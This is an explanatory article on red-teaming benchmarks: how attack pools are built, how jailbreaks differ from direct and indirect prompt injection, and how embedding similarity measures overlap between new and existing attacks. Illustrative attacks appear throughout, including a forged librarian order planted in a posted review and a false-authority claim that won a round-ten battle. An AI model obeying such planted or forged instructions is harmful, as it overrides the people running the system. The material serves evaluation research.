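# Overlap between newly generated adversarial attacks and existing benchmark attack pools

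## What is an attack pool, and what does it mean for a benchmark to cover attacks?

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Companies that build products on these models add their own rules, usually in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. An attack is text meant to make a model break its instructions or safety rules. Researchers use standard tests, called benchmarks, to measure how well models resist attacks. Many benchmarks rely on an attack pool, a fixed collection of attacks that the designers gather before the evaluation and reuse on every model.

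Researchers can also have a language model write new attacks while the test is running. These attacks may look very different from those in the pools. Whether this difference means the pools leave out whole kinds of attack depends on what the pools contain and on how "covering" attacks is defined.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a public library has an assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers visitors in a chat window and summarises the book reviews they post on the library's website. The librarians have instructed it not to reveal the answer to the weekly quiz or favour any book over another.

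In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and the attacker's text competes with the instructions of whoever runs the system. For example, a visitor who wants the quiz answer poses as the head librarian in the chat and orders the assistant to reveal it. In indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives inside material that the model was only supposed to process. Without using the chat, a visitor could post a book review that includes a paragraph addressed to the assistant, also in the head librarian's name. The next time the assistant summarises the reviews, it reads that paragraph with the rest and may obey it.

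Both work because a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025).

A jailbreak is different from an injection, though the two often occur together. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, which it attacks to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. They define an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user. Developers don't train models to guard a library quiz, so the false librarian's order is an injection but not a jailbreak. A harmful request presented as fiction to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak. Usage varies, however, so the label on a test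 set doesn't reliably show which kinds of attack it contains. For example, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and also describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

### The four parts of an attack

It helps to take an attack apart. The goal is what the attacker wants the target to do or reveal. The technique is how the text is built to get that goal past the target. The scenario is the task, role and surrounding text in which the target meets the attack, and the delivery channel is the route by which the text reaches it. Here are four attacks on the library assistant:

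| Attack | Goal | Technique | Scenario | Delivery channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged order in the chat | Quiz answer | False authority | Answering a visitor | Chat message |
| Forged order in a review | Quiz answer | False authority | Summarising reviews | Posted review |
| Forged request for praise | Praise for one cookbook | False authority | Summarising reviews | Posted review |
| Story about the quiz | Quiz answer | Fiction | Answering a visitor | Chat message |

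An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique. The forged order in the chat and the forged request for praise belong to the same family, although they have different goals, reach the assistant by different routes and occur during different tasks. The story about the quiz matches the forged chat order in everything except technique, so it belongs to another family. Whether two attacks are "the same" therefore depends on which part is being compared.

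Researchers divide attacks along similar lines. Damianakis and Psounis separate the request from its construction and its delivery, and classify only the construction, because an attacker can freely change the topic and the channel while keeping the same construction. The scenario should be considered separately because it can determine whether a text is an attack at all. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, an assistant that sends the report has followed a stranger's order, but the same sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions.

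### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), a fraction whose denominator changes from one benchmark to the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version. For n goals, with up to K responses to each,

ASR = (goals for which at least one of the K responses counts as a success) / n

This is a share of goals, and it rises with K even if the attack gets no better. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 attempts.

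The choice of judge matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three models. When they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of the 150 request-model pairs. When they used another model to judge whether the response gave specific and convincing help, the success rate was 2.7%. Many of the responses counted as successes by the first method only translated the request back into English.

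Other benchmarks calculate success rates over different units. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met, where each case pairs one user task with one attacker goal. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports the share of battles, each a series of up to 15 attempts, that the attacker wins. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that many conclusions drawn from ASR rest on comparisons between rates that don't measure the same thing.

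### How a pool is made

The b3 benchmark, for example, takes its attacks from a game described in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 947 people to break ten invented AI applications. Each player faced one of seven models and received a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75 and so counted as successes. The researchers then sent every successful attack to all seven models, averaged the scores, and kept the seven best attacks for each combination of application and defence level. With ten applications and three levels, that left 210 attacks.

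They then ran those 210 attacks on 31 models. Each application's 21 attacks were run five times at each of the three defence levels, giving 3,150 responses per model. The main advantage of a pool is that every model faces the same texts, so a difference in score can't be due to one model having met a luckier attacker. The disadvantages are that the attacks can't adapt to the model being tested and that the selection reflects what worked on seven particular models in 2025.

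Bazinska and colleagues also withhold the 210 attacks from the public release, partly to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. The average attack in the public data scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the withheld ones. Anyone who compares new attacks with the public version of b3 is therefore comparing them with attacks that are weaker on average than the withheld ones.

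### What the published collections contain

Some well-known collections are lists of harmful requests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests in six categories, such as disinformation and non-violent crime. The researchers selected requests that leading models refused and whose answers a person could check. Each request states a goal, which a researcher rewrites using a jailbreak method before sending it to the model. Comparing a new attack with StrongREJECT therefore means comparing a finished attack with a bare goal.

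*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a list of 100 harmful behaviours and, separately, a growing repository of the attack texts that various methods produced for them. Lists of behaviours overlap across benchmarks, as about 10% of StrongREJECT and 18% of the JailbreakBench behaviours come from AdvBench, an older list of 520 requests written by a language model.

Collections of human-written attacks, such as b3 and MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), hold finished texts. To build MHJ, Li, Han and colleagues (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, 2024) hired experienced red teamers, people who attack systems to test them. MHJ contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations, and each conversation counts as one attack. The researchers kept only the successful ones, and the red teamers labelled each with its main tactic. More than nine in ten of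 the successful attacks on requests from HarmBench, another list of harmful behaviours, took more than one turn, so a single prompt taken from MHJ may look innocent.

Agent test suites supply scenarios. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a bank account. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank) and crosses every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there:

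40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

Those 629 cases contain 27 attacker goals. In the main experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues wrapped all 27 in one generic template, so they used only one technique. They designed the suite to be extended, with marked places, such as in emails or files, where researchers can insert their own attacks. The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

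In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user is the attacker and asks the agent outright for something harmful. The suite's 440 tasks are 110 base tasks in four versions each, with or without certain details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first.

A benchmark can generate attacks during the evaluation instead of drawing them from a collection. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a language model receives a scenario and an objective, writes an attack, and changes its next attempt after seeing the target's response, which makes it an adaptive attacker. The researchers fix the 21 scenarios and the rules in advance, but the attacks depend on which model writes them and which model they target.

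A newly generated attack joins a pool as soon as someone saves and reuses it, so the two approaches are less distinct than they seem. Jain and colleagues replayed the attack sequences from 62 successful battles. All of these sequences had worked once, but with their wording fixed, they succeeded in only 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% against other models.

### Overlap, contamination, coverage and representativeness

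Overlap, contamination, coverage and representativeness mean different things, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Overlap is the extent to which two sets contain the same or nearly the same attacks. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the data used to train or tune a model or a defence. Coverage is the share of a stated list or population of attack kinds that a test set contains. Representativeness is how closely the mix of attacks in a test set matches a stated population of attacks.

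In the library example, suppose last year's logs hold 100 attacks on the assistant: 80 that rely on false authority, 15 on fiction, and 5 on encoding the request to evade a filter. The librarians ask writers who have never seen the logs to produce a test pool of 30 attacks, ten from each family. The pool covers all three families, but it probably shares almost no sentences with the logs, so the overlap is close to zero. It is also unrepresentative of the logs, because encoded attacks make up a third of the pool and only 5% of the logs.

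The mix of attacks in a pool changes the score. If the assistant gives way to one in ten authority and fiction attacks and seven in ten encoded ones, its ASR, as a share of attempts, is 9 out of 30 on the pool, or 30%. If the attacks were mixed as they are in the logs, it would be 13%. A pool of 16 authority attacks and 4 fiction attacks would match the logs far better and give an ASR of about 10%. But it would cover only two of the three families, and the librarians would not learn that the assistant has one serious weakness, to encoded attacks.

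Now a vendor trains a filter on the 30 attacks and sells it to the library. This contaminates the pool for that filter. The pool's coverage and representativeness are unchanged, but the librarians can no longer tell from a good score how the filter would handle attacks that were not in its training data. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al.) guards against contamination by keeping 30% of its tasks private and by including a canary string in the public files, a unique marker that helps developers filter those files out of training data.

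A claim that a benchmark covers or represents attacks is meaningful only if it specifies the population of attacks. That population can't be all possible attacks, because Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and no test set contains a noticeable share of them. Designers therefore work from lists. Bazinska and colleagues state that b3 covers every delivery route and every broad attacker objective, which is true for the list they drew up themselves. Chao and colleagues call the JailbreakBench behaviours "representative", but these behaviours are kinds of misuse, sorted into ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. A list of goals can represent misuse very well without including any attack techniques. Large benchmarks can also have poor coverage. Chang and colleagues warn that thousands of samples may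 test only a handful of attack properties, and their survey of nine benchmarks found gaps.

A test set that represents automated attacks can rank two defences in the opposite order from one that represents patient human attackers. Li and colleagues compared two defences, Cygnet and RR. Cygnet held up better against automated attacks, but human red teamers broke it more often than RR. The automated results for Cygnet came from its developers' own paper, so the comparison is rough.

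### Comparing texts by their embeddings

To compare thousands of attacks, researchers usually use an encoder, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several hundred numbers long. Texts that the encoder treats as alike have embeddings that lie close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b, it equals a·b / (|a||b|), where a·b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0, which means they are at a right angle. What counts as "alike" depends on the encoder. Damianakis and Psounis point out that ordinary encoders place a text by its meaning, including its topic and what it asks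 for, which may not match how the attack is built. Such an encoder would probably place the forged order in the library's chat closer to the story about the quiz, because both concern the quiz answer, than to the forged request for praise, which uses the same technique as the order.

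## How is overlap between two sets of attacks measured with embeddings?

Cosine similarity gives one number for each pair of texts, so comparing 300 new attacks with a pool of 1,000 produces 300,000 numbers, which researchers have to summarise. Depending on the summary they choose, they could conclude from the same numbers either that the pool contains a near copy of every new attack or that the two sets have almost nothing in common.

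### From texts to a table of similarities

Researchers first choose whether to embed everything the target received, only the part the attacker wrote, or only the attack's goal. They need to use the same kind of text for both sets. If the existing pool contains whole book reviews with attacks planted in them, and the new set contains only the planted paragraphs, two identical attacks would have a similarity score below 1 because the rest of the review changes the embedding.

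The next step is to clean the texts, usually by removing exact duplicates, formatting and any wrapper that all the attacks in a set share. This takes judgement, since a string of odd characters may be either an encoded request or a leftover from a file format. Filler can also distort the scores. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write attacks and rewarded it for making each attack different from its earlier ones. The model could easily earn that reward by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length.

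Encoders also have a length limit. The popular small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to its Hugging Face model page, *all MiniLM L6 v2*. Two attacks that differ only after that point therefore get identical embeddings and a similarity of 1. For longer attacks, researchers can choose an encoder with a higher limit or split each text and compare the parts.

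The encoder then turns each text into an embedding. MiniLM produces 384 numbers for every word piece and averages them over the text. Normalising comes next, which means dividing each embedding by its length. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every embedding now has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two texts is just the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For m new attacks with embeddings a₁ to aₘ, and n pool attacks with embeddings b₁ to bₙ, the result is a table with m rows and n columns. The entry in row i and column j is

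sᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

Some researchers remove part of each embedding before this comparison. Beutel and colleagues wanted to reward new styles of attack rather than new goals. They took the embeddings of all the goals in a batch and worked out the subspace that these span, meaning every direction that some mix of the goals can produce. They then subtracted the part of each attack's embedding that lies in this subspace:

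φ_style = φ − φP

Here φ is the original embedding and P is the matrix that projects it onto the goal subspace. This step can change which set looks more varied. Beutel and colleagues trained one attack generator to vary the whole embedding of its attacks and another to vary only the style part. On jailbreaks, the generator trained on the whole embedding had slightly higher overall diversity (0.15 against 0.14) but lower style diversity (0.38 against 0.48). The scores varied a lot between training runs, so neither difference is reliable.

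### Mean pairwise similarity

The simplest summary is the average of the whole table:

mean pairwise similarity = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ

With normalised embeddings, the mean cosine similarity across all pairs of new and pool attacks equals the dot product ā · b̄, where ā is the average embedding of the new attacks and b̄ is the average embedding of the pool. The mean similarity therefore depends only on these two averages. The embeddings of individual new attacks can change, and even match those of pool attacks exactly, without affecting it, as long as both averages stay the same.

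A varied set can have a low mean pairwise similarity even to itself. Suppose each attack in a pool of 100 scores 0.02 with the other 99, and the pool is compared with an exact copy. Each attack scores 1 with its duplicate and 0.02 with everything else, so the mean is (1 + 99 × 0.02) / 100, or about 0.03. A mean of 0.03 between new attacks and this pool would therefore be consistent with the two sets being identical. Researchers who report the mean between two sets should also report the mean within each set, which shows how high the mean between them could reasonably be.

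### Nearest-neighbour similarity

To look for copies, researchers take the highest value in each row of the table:

nearest-neighbour similarity of aᵢ = maxⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)

This is the similarity between a new attack and the most similar attack in the pool. Beutel and colleagues used the same idea for their reward, which is 1 minus the highest similarity between an attack and any of the earlier attempts at the same goal. The m values can be averaged, but an average of 0.6 could come from attacks that all score about 0.6 or from a mixture of near copies and unrelated texts. A histogram shows the difference. Another option is to choose a threshold τ and report

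share above threshold = (number of new attacks with nearest-neighbour similarity of at least τ) / m

Overlap depends on which set is matched against the other. If 50 new attacks all paraphrase a single attack in a pool of 100, then 100% of the new attacks have a match in the pool, but only 1% of the pool attacks have a match among the new ones. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Chamfer distance, a measure from computer vision, averages nearest-neighbour distances in both directions. For attack pools, it is usually better to report the two directions separately. A low share of new attacks with a match means that the pool lacks texts like the new ones, while a low share of pool attacks with a match may only mean that the generator repeats itself.

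### Neighbourhood coverage

A fixed threshold treats all attacks alike, although some kinds of attack resemble one another much more closely than others. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called coverage that adjusts for these differences. They designed it to check whether computer-generated images cover the variety of real ones. Applied to attacks, it is the share of new attacks that have a pool attack in their local neighbourhood. It is called "neighbourhood coverage" here to distinguish it from coverage of attack kinds.

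The calculation has three steps. For each new attack aᵢ, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new attacks, and call this rₖ(aᵢ). Draw a sphere of that radius around aᵢ. Then check whether any pool attack lies inside:

neighbourhood coverage = (number of new attacks aᵢ for which some bⱼ satisfies ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖ ≤ rₖ(aᵢ)) / m

The distance ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between a and b. For normalised embeddings, its square is 2 − 2(a · b), so a higher cosine similarity always means a shorter distance.

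The spheres surround the new attacks rather than the pool attacks so that one unusual text in the pool doesn't seem to cover many attacks that are nothing like it. An unusual text sits far from its neighbours, so its sphere is very large. Naeem and colleagues showed that an older measure, which draws spheres around the items doing the covering, counts everything inside these oversized spheres as covered.

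Naeem and colleagues also worked out what score to expect when both sets come from the same source. With m new attacks and n pool attacks, it is

1 − [(m − 1)(m − 2)…(m − k)] / [(m + n − 1)(m + n − 2)…(m + n − k)]

When the two sets are very large and equal in size, the expected score approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The researchers used 10,000 items on each side and k = 5, which gives about 0.97. Attack pools are often much smaller. With 1,000 new attacks, a pool of 100 and k = 5, the expected score is only 0.38. The pool would fail to cover most of the new attacks even if the same people had written both sets in the same way, so the score should be compared with its expected value, not with 1.

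### A pool of near copies and a pool without any

Suppose each new attack has one near copy in a pool of 100, with a similarity of 0.95, and scores 0.02 with the other 99. The mean pairwise similarity is

(0.95 + 99 × 0.02) / 100 = 0.029

In another hypothetical comparison, every attack in a different pool of 100 scores 0.14 with each of the same new attacks. Both background values are realistic, since the 2026 comparison of newly generated attacks with six benchmarks gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14. The new attacks in this example score 0.02 with one another.

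| Summary | Pool of near copies | Pool without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Share of new attacks above 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| Neighbourhood coverage | 100% | 100% |

The mean is almost five times higher for the pool that contains no copies. Ranking pools by their mean similarity to new attacks would put the pool that already holds a version of every new attack last. The single high value in each row has only 1% of the weight in the average, and that share shrinks as the pool grows. With 1,000 attacks in the pool, the mean would be 0.021.

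Neighbourhood coverage is 100% for the pool without copies because the new attacks are very unlike one another. A pool attack with a similarity of 0.14 to each new attack is closer to it than the other new attacks are, so it falls inside the sphere. If the new attacks had a similarity of 0.30 to one another, the pool attack would fall outside, and coverage would drop to 0%. Coverage can also be too low when a generator writes the same attack over and over, because the spheres become tiny and even a good paraphrase in the pool can fall outside them. Researchers should therefore remove near duplicates from the new set first.

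### Variety within one set

Since these results depend on how varied each set is, it helps to measure variety separately. The most common measure is mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs in a set of n texts:

mean pairwise distance = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (1 − xᵢ · xⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

The mean pairwise distance becomes less informative as variety increases. If a large set divides evenly into g groups, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, its mean pairwise distance is about 1 − 1/g. Doubling the number of groups from 2 to 4 raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.75, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises the mean only from 0.95 to 0.975.

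Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative that would double in both cases. It starts from the n × n table K of similarities within the set. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

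The result is an effective number of different items. It equals 1 if all n texts are the same and n if every pair has a similarity of 0. For four attacks that form two pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

The Vendi score also reflects how evenly a set is spread. The library's logs contain 80 attacks that rely on false authority, 15 on fiction and 5 on encoding, while its test pool has ten of each. An ideal encoder would give a similarity of 1 to two attacks from the same family and 0 to any other pair, a cleaner separation than any real encoder achieves. With that encoder, the pool's Vendi score would be 3, but the logs would score only 1.85 because one family dominates them.

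The Vendi score describes a single set, but two properties that Friedman and Dieng proved allow a rough test of overlap between two sets. If two equally large sets each score V, the combined set also scores V when one is a copy of the other, and 2V when every similarity between them is 0. The increase in score from combining two sets therefore indicates how much new material one adds to the other.

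Su and colleagues tested 21 measures of variety. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, and changed one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. They checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure, which uses a graph of the embeddings, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order. The average was 0.82 for mean nearest-neighbour distance within the set and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did worse on all three properties, and they advise against using it. Their test covered single sentences and variety within one set, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks or overlap. They also warn that some measures are sums that grow with the number of texts, so these can't be used to compare a pool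 of 210 attacks with one of 3,000.

Each summary suits a different question:

| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| Does the pool contain a near copy of this attack? | Nearest-neighbour similarity |
| What share of the new attacks have a near copy in the pool? | Share above a calibrated threshold |
| Does the pool have texts in the areas where the new attacks lie? | Neighbourhood coverage, against its expected value |
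| Are the two sets alike on average, for instance in topic? | Mean pairwise similarity, against the means within each set |
| How varied is one set? | Vendi score or mean nearest-neighbour distance within the set |

None of these measures counts attack techniques. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from one rival method scored as varied but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, point out that small changes in wording can inflate embedding distances. They label each successful attack by its technique and report the share of known techniques that worked at least once.

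### Calibrating a threshold

A threshold such as 0.80 means little until researchers know how their encoder scores texts whose relationship is already clear. To find out, they need paraphrases of pool attacks that keep the same goal and technique, as well as attacks that have no counterpart in the pool. The attacks without a counterpart should be difficult cases, such as ones that share a topic or format with pool attacks, because almost any threshold would seem to work on texts about unrelated subjects.

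It is best to compare the test texts with the whole pool, as in the real measurement, because a larger pool gives each new attack more chances of a false match. If an encoder wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a pool of n attacks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 19% for a pool of 210 and 63% for a pool of 1,000. A threshold that works for a small pool can therefore be too low for a large one.

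In a hypothetical example, researchers compare a few hundred paraphrases of pool attacks, and an equal number of attacks with no counterpart in the pool, with the full pool at three thresholds. They then measure the overlap of a new set in which 20% of the attacks are paraphrases of pool attacks.

| Threshold | Paraphrases matched | Attacks without a counterpart matched | Share of the new set matched |
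|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 98% | 12% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 3% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 0% | 12% |

The measured overlap ranges from 12% to 29%, although the true value never changes. With the error rates known, researchers can correct for them:

estimated share = (share matched − false match rate) / (paraphrase match rate − false match rate)

At 0.90, this gives 12 / 60, or 20%. At 0.70, using the unrounded share of 29.2%, it gives 17.2 / 86, also 20%. With real data, the two estimates will not match this closely, partly because the paraphrases in the calibration set may be easier or harder to recognise than those in the new set. But without the two error rates, a reader can't tell whether a reported overlap of 12% is too low.

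The similarity threshold has to be recalibrated for every encoder. Similarities from E5, a family of encoders, mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0, according to Hugging Face's documentation for one of the models, *e5 small v2*. A user in the Hugging Face discussion thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences* reports scores of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read" and 0.84 for "glass" and "smelly", so a threshold of 0.80 would count the second pair as a match.

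A training setting called the temperature can cause an encoder's similarity scores to crowd together near the top of the scale. During training, the encoder has to pick out a text's true partner from a group of candidates, each weighted in proportion to exp(similarity / temperature). E5's developers used a temperature of 0.01, so a partner that scores just 0.05 higher than another candidate gets e⁵, or about 148, times its weight. At a temperature of 0.05, which Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* gives as the default for a widely used family of encoders, the same lead gives the partner only e, or about 2.7, times the weight. An encoder trained at a low temperature can therefore do well in training with very small gaps between the scores of related and unrelated texts. The order of the scores is still useful, and search requires only the order.

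One user in that thread tried to fix the problem by stretching the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This keeps the order, but each value depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Adding a single pair with a lower score would change almost every value. Calibrating with known pairs avoids this dependence.

The best choice of summary can depend on the encoder. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test, mean pairwise distance with the MiniLM encoder was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their balance. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with an E5 encoder it was strong on balance but weak on the number of categories.

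### Similarity checks in the PHANTOM dataset

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds to look for repetition within a collection of 47,524 attacks on models that accept both images and text. Choosing a threshold raises the same problem here as it does when comparing two sets.

They first merged lists of harmful goals from four benchmarks, added 747 on child safety and compared all the goals using MiniLM. They then removed goals until no pair had a similarity above 0.90. The original lists add up to 8,063 goals and the final list has 7,826, so this step seems to have removed 237, or 2.9%. A threshold of 0.85 flagged 376 goals (4.7%), and 0.80 flagged 661 (8.2%). The researchers kept to 0.90 because they saw that 0.80 often grouped goals with different meanings. This was a simple form of calibration, although they don't report how often each threshold was wrong.

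They then checked the text of the finished attacks. For each threshold τ, they formed groups in which the prompts score at least τ with one another, kept one prompt per group as its representative and counted the rest as redundant:

redundancy = Σ (group size − 1) / (number of prompts) × 100%

A set of ten prompts with one group of four matching prompts and no other matches would have a redundancy of 30%. The researchers report rates for two attack methods. In BAP, a language model rewrites a prompt until it works alongside an altered image. In IDEATOR, a language model holds a short conversation with the target, using new images and text at each turn.

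| Attack method | Redundancy at 0.80 | Redundancy at 0.85 | Redundancy at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 12.10% | 10.27% | 9.72% |
| IDEATOR | 1.76% | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Both together | 11.58% | 9.59% | 8.91% |

About four-fifths of BAP's redundancy at a threshold of 0.80 remains at 0.90, so most of its repeated prompts are very close copies. For IDEATOR, only an eighth remains. Most of its matches lie between 0.80 and 0.90, where a match may not mean that two texts are the same, so only the low rate at 0.90 is reliable evidence of repetition. Redundancy also varies with the model the attacks were written for: at 0.90, it was 12.55% for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.38% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Some repetition is expected because the collection often has several attacks for the same goal.

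Gallivanone and colleagues left out the 13,283 attacks made with a method called MML, which hides the harmful request in an image and adds a text with instructions for recovering it. The instructions follow one template, so the texts would all have scored close to 100% similarity with one another, whatever the images requested. Removing these "duplicates" would have deleted thousands of attacks with different goals. The same problem would affect a comparison with another pool. Because the MML texts would have nearly the same embedding, they would all have nearly the same similarity to any given pool attack, and comparing all 13,283 would give researchers little more information than comparing one.

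## What did the 2026 comparison of newly generated attacks with six existing benchmarks find?

Jain and colleagues compared the attacks in their benchmark, where language models write every attack during the test, with texts from six existing benchmarks. The mean pairwise similarity ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. In July 2026, they presented this range as a finding in their paper's abstract. In September, they reported the same range but moved the comparison to an appendix and cautioned that the figures are not coverage rankings.

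The earlier abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, states that most safety benchmarks use fixed attack pools. It later reports in a single sentence that three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone, and that the generated attacks had low similarity to attacks in existing benchmarks. A reader could easily conclude that the new benchmark finds kinds of successful attacks that the pools lack. For comparison, the July text also gave the similarity among the researchers' own attacks, 0.21, which is higher than those attacks' similarity to any of the six benchmarks. The September abstract mentions neither fixed pools nor similarity.

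### The design and the six scores

The researchers truncated texts to 2,000 characters and embedded them with the MiniLM encoder, which turns each text into 384 numbers. They embedded 1,027 texts: 250 of their own attacks and 777 from the existing benchmarks.

Of those 777 texts, 250 came from b3. The remaining 527 are consistent with a limit of 250 texts per benchmark. Under that limit, StrongREJECT would supply 250 of its 313 requests, and the other four benchmarks would supply every item that the team ran on its target models: 100 from JailbreakBench, 100 from MHJ, 32 from AgentHarm and 45 from IPI, a set of indirect prompt injection tests for coding agents.

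| Benchmark | Typical text | Mean similarity to the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Open request for a harmful task | 0.020 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful request | 0.020 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful behaviour | 0.043 |
| MHJ | Conversation in which a person broke a model | 0.060 |
| IPI | Instruction planted in a coding agent's material | 0.068 |
| b3 | Human-written attack on an AI application | 0.140 |

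These scores are very low, even for an encoder that spreads texts over a wide range. The *SentenceTransformers Documentation*, which covers the software library most people use to run MiniLM, gives an example for comparison. Two sentences about good weather have a similarity of 0.67, while a sentence about driving to a stadium scores 0.10 with one of them and 0.14 with the other. By this comparison, the average new attack is about as close to the average b3 attack as a sentence about the weather is to one about a stadium.

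The three short sentences are only a rough reference point, since the attacks may run to several paragraphs, but they help put the 0.21 in perspective. The researchers' own attacks come from three models working on 21 scenarios, yet their average similarity to one another is much closer to that of unrelated sentences than to that of the two weather sentences. If the measure scores attacks with so much in common this low, a low score with someone else's attacks is not surprising.

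### Most of the new attacks were opening attempts

The selection script took attacks from the first round of each battle, so most of the 250 texts were opening attempts, written before the attacker had any response to adapt to.

Jain and colleagues found only 3 first-round successes in 945 battles, so a random sample of 250 opening attempts would contain 0.8 successful ones on average. The sentence in the ICML abstract therefore combines a count of successful attacks with a similarity score for attacks that nearly all failed.

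This matters because an attack can change a lot during a battle. In Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the same three researchers describe a battle from a competition they ran on these scenarios. The target had to accept or reject a research paper whose score was below the threshold. The attacker opened with a polite rebuttal and later tried a bare claim to speak for the system, but both failed. In round ten, the attacker won by combining that claim with a plausible reason and the name of a committee.

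Embedding the polite rebuttal would reveal little about the attack that won. Similarity scores for the later, winning attacks could be lower than the published ones, but they could also be higher. The winning attempt relied on false authority, which is a familiar technique, and adaptation may often push attackers towards methods that the pools already contain.

Opening attempts are also repetitive. Each of three attacker models faced each of three targets five times in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles. An attacker cannot distinguish between targets before the first response, so the battles began from only 63 combinations of attacker and scenario, each repeated 15 times. Even a sample of 250 spread evenly across these combinations would contain about four versions of each opening.

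The archive doesn't show which texts the researchers used, so nobody can check whether the sample was balanced. Each attacker model took part in 315 battles, so a single model could have written all 250 texts. Some scenarios may also have supplied many texts and others none. Either imbalance would affect all six scores and the 0.21.

### The other benchmarks contain different kinds of text

AgentHarm, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench have the three lowest scores, and their texts are mainly requests. JailbreakBench also has a repository of finished attacks, but the comparison probably used its list of behaviours, since the count of 100 matches that list. These texts state goals but contain little or no technique, so comparing the new attacks with them can't show whether the attacks use new techniques.

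The three benchmarks that contain finished attacks have the highest scores, and the three that contain requests have the lowest. If the scores were unrelated to the type of text, this ordering would occur only one time in 20. Six benchmarks are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the simplest explanation, that the encoder responded to the texts' topics and phrasing.

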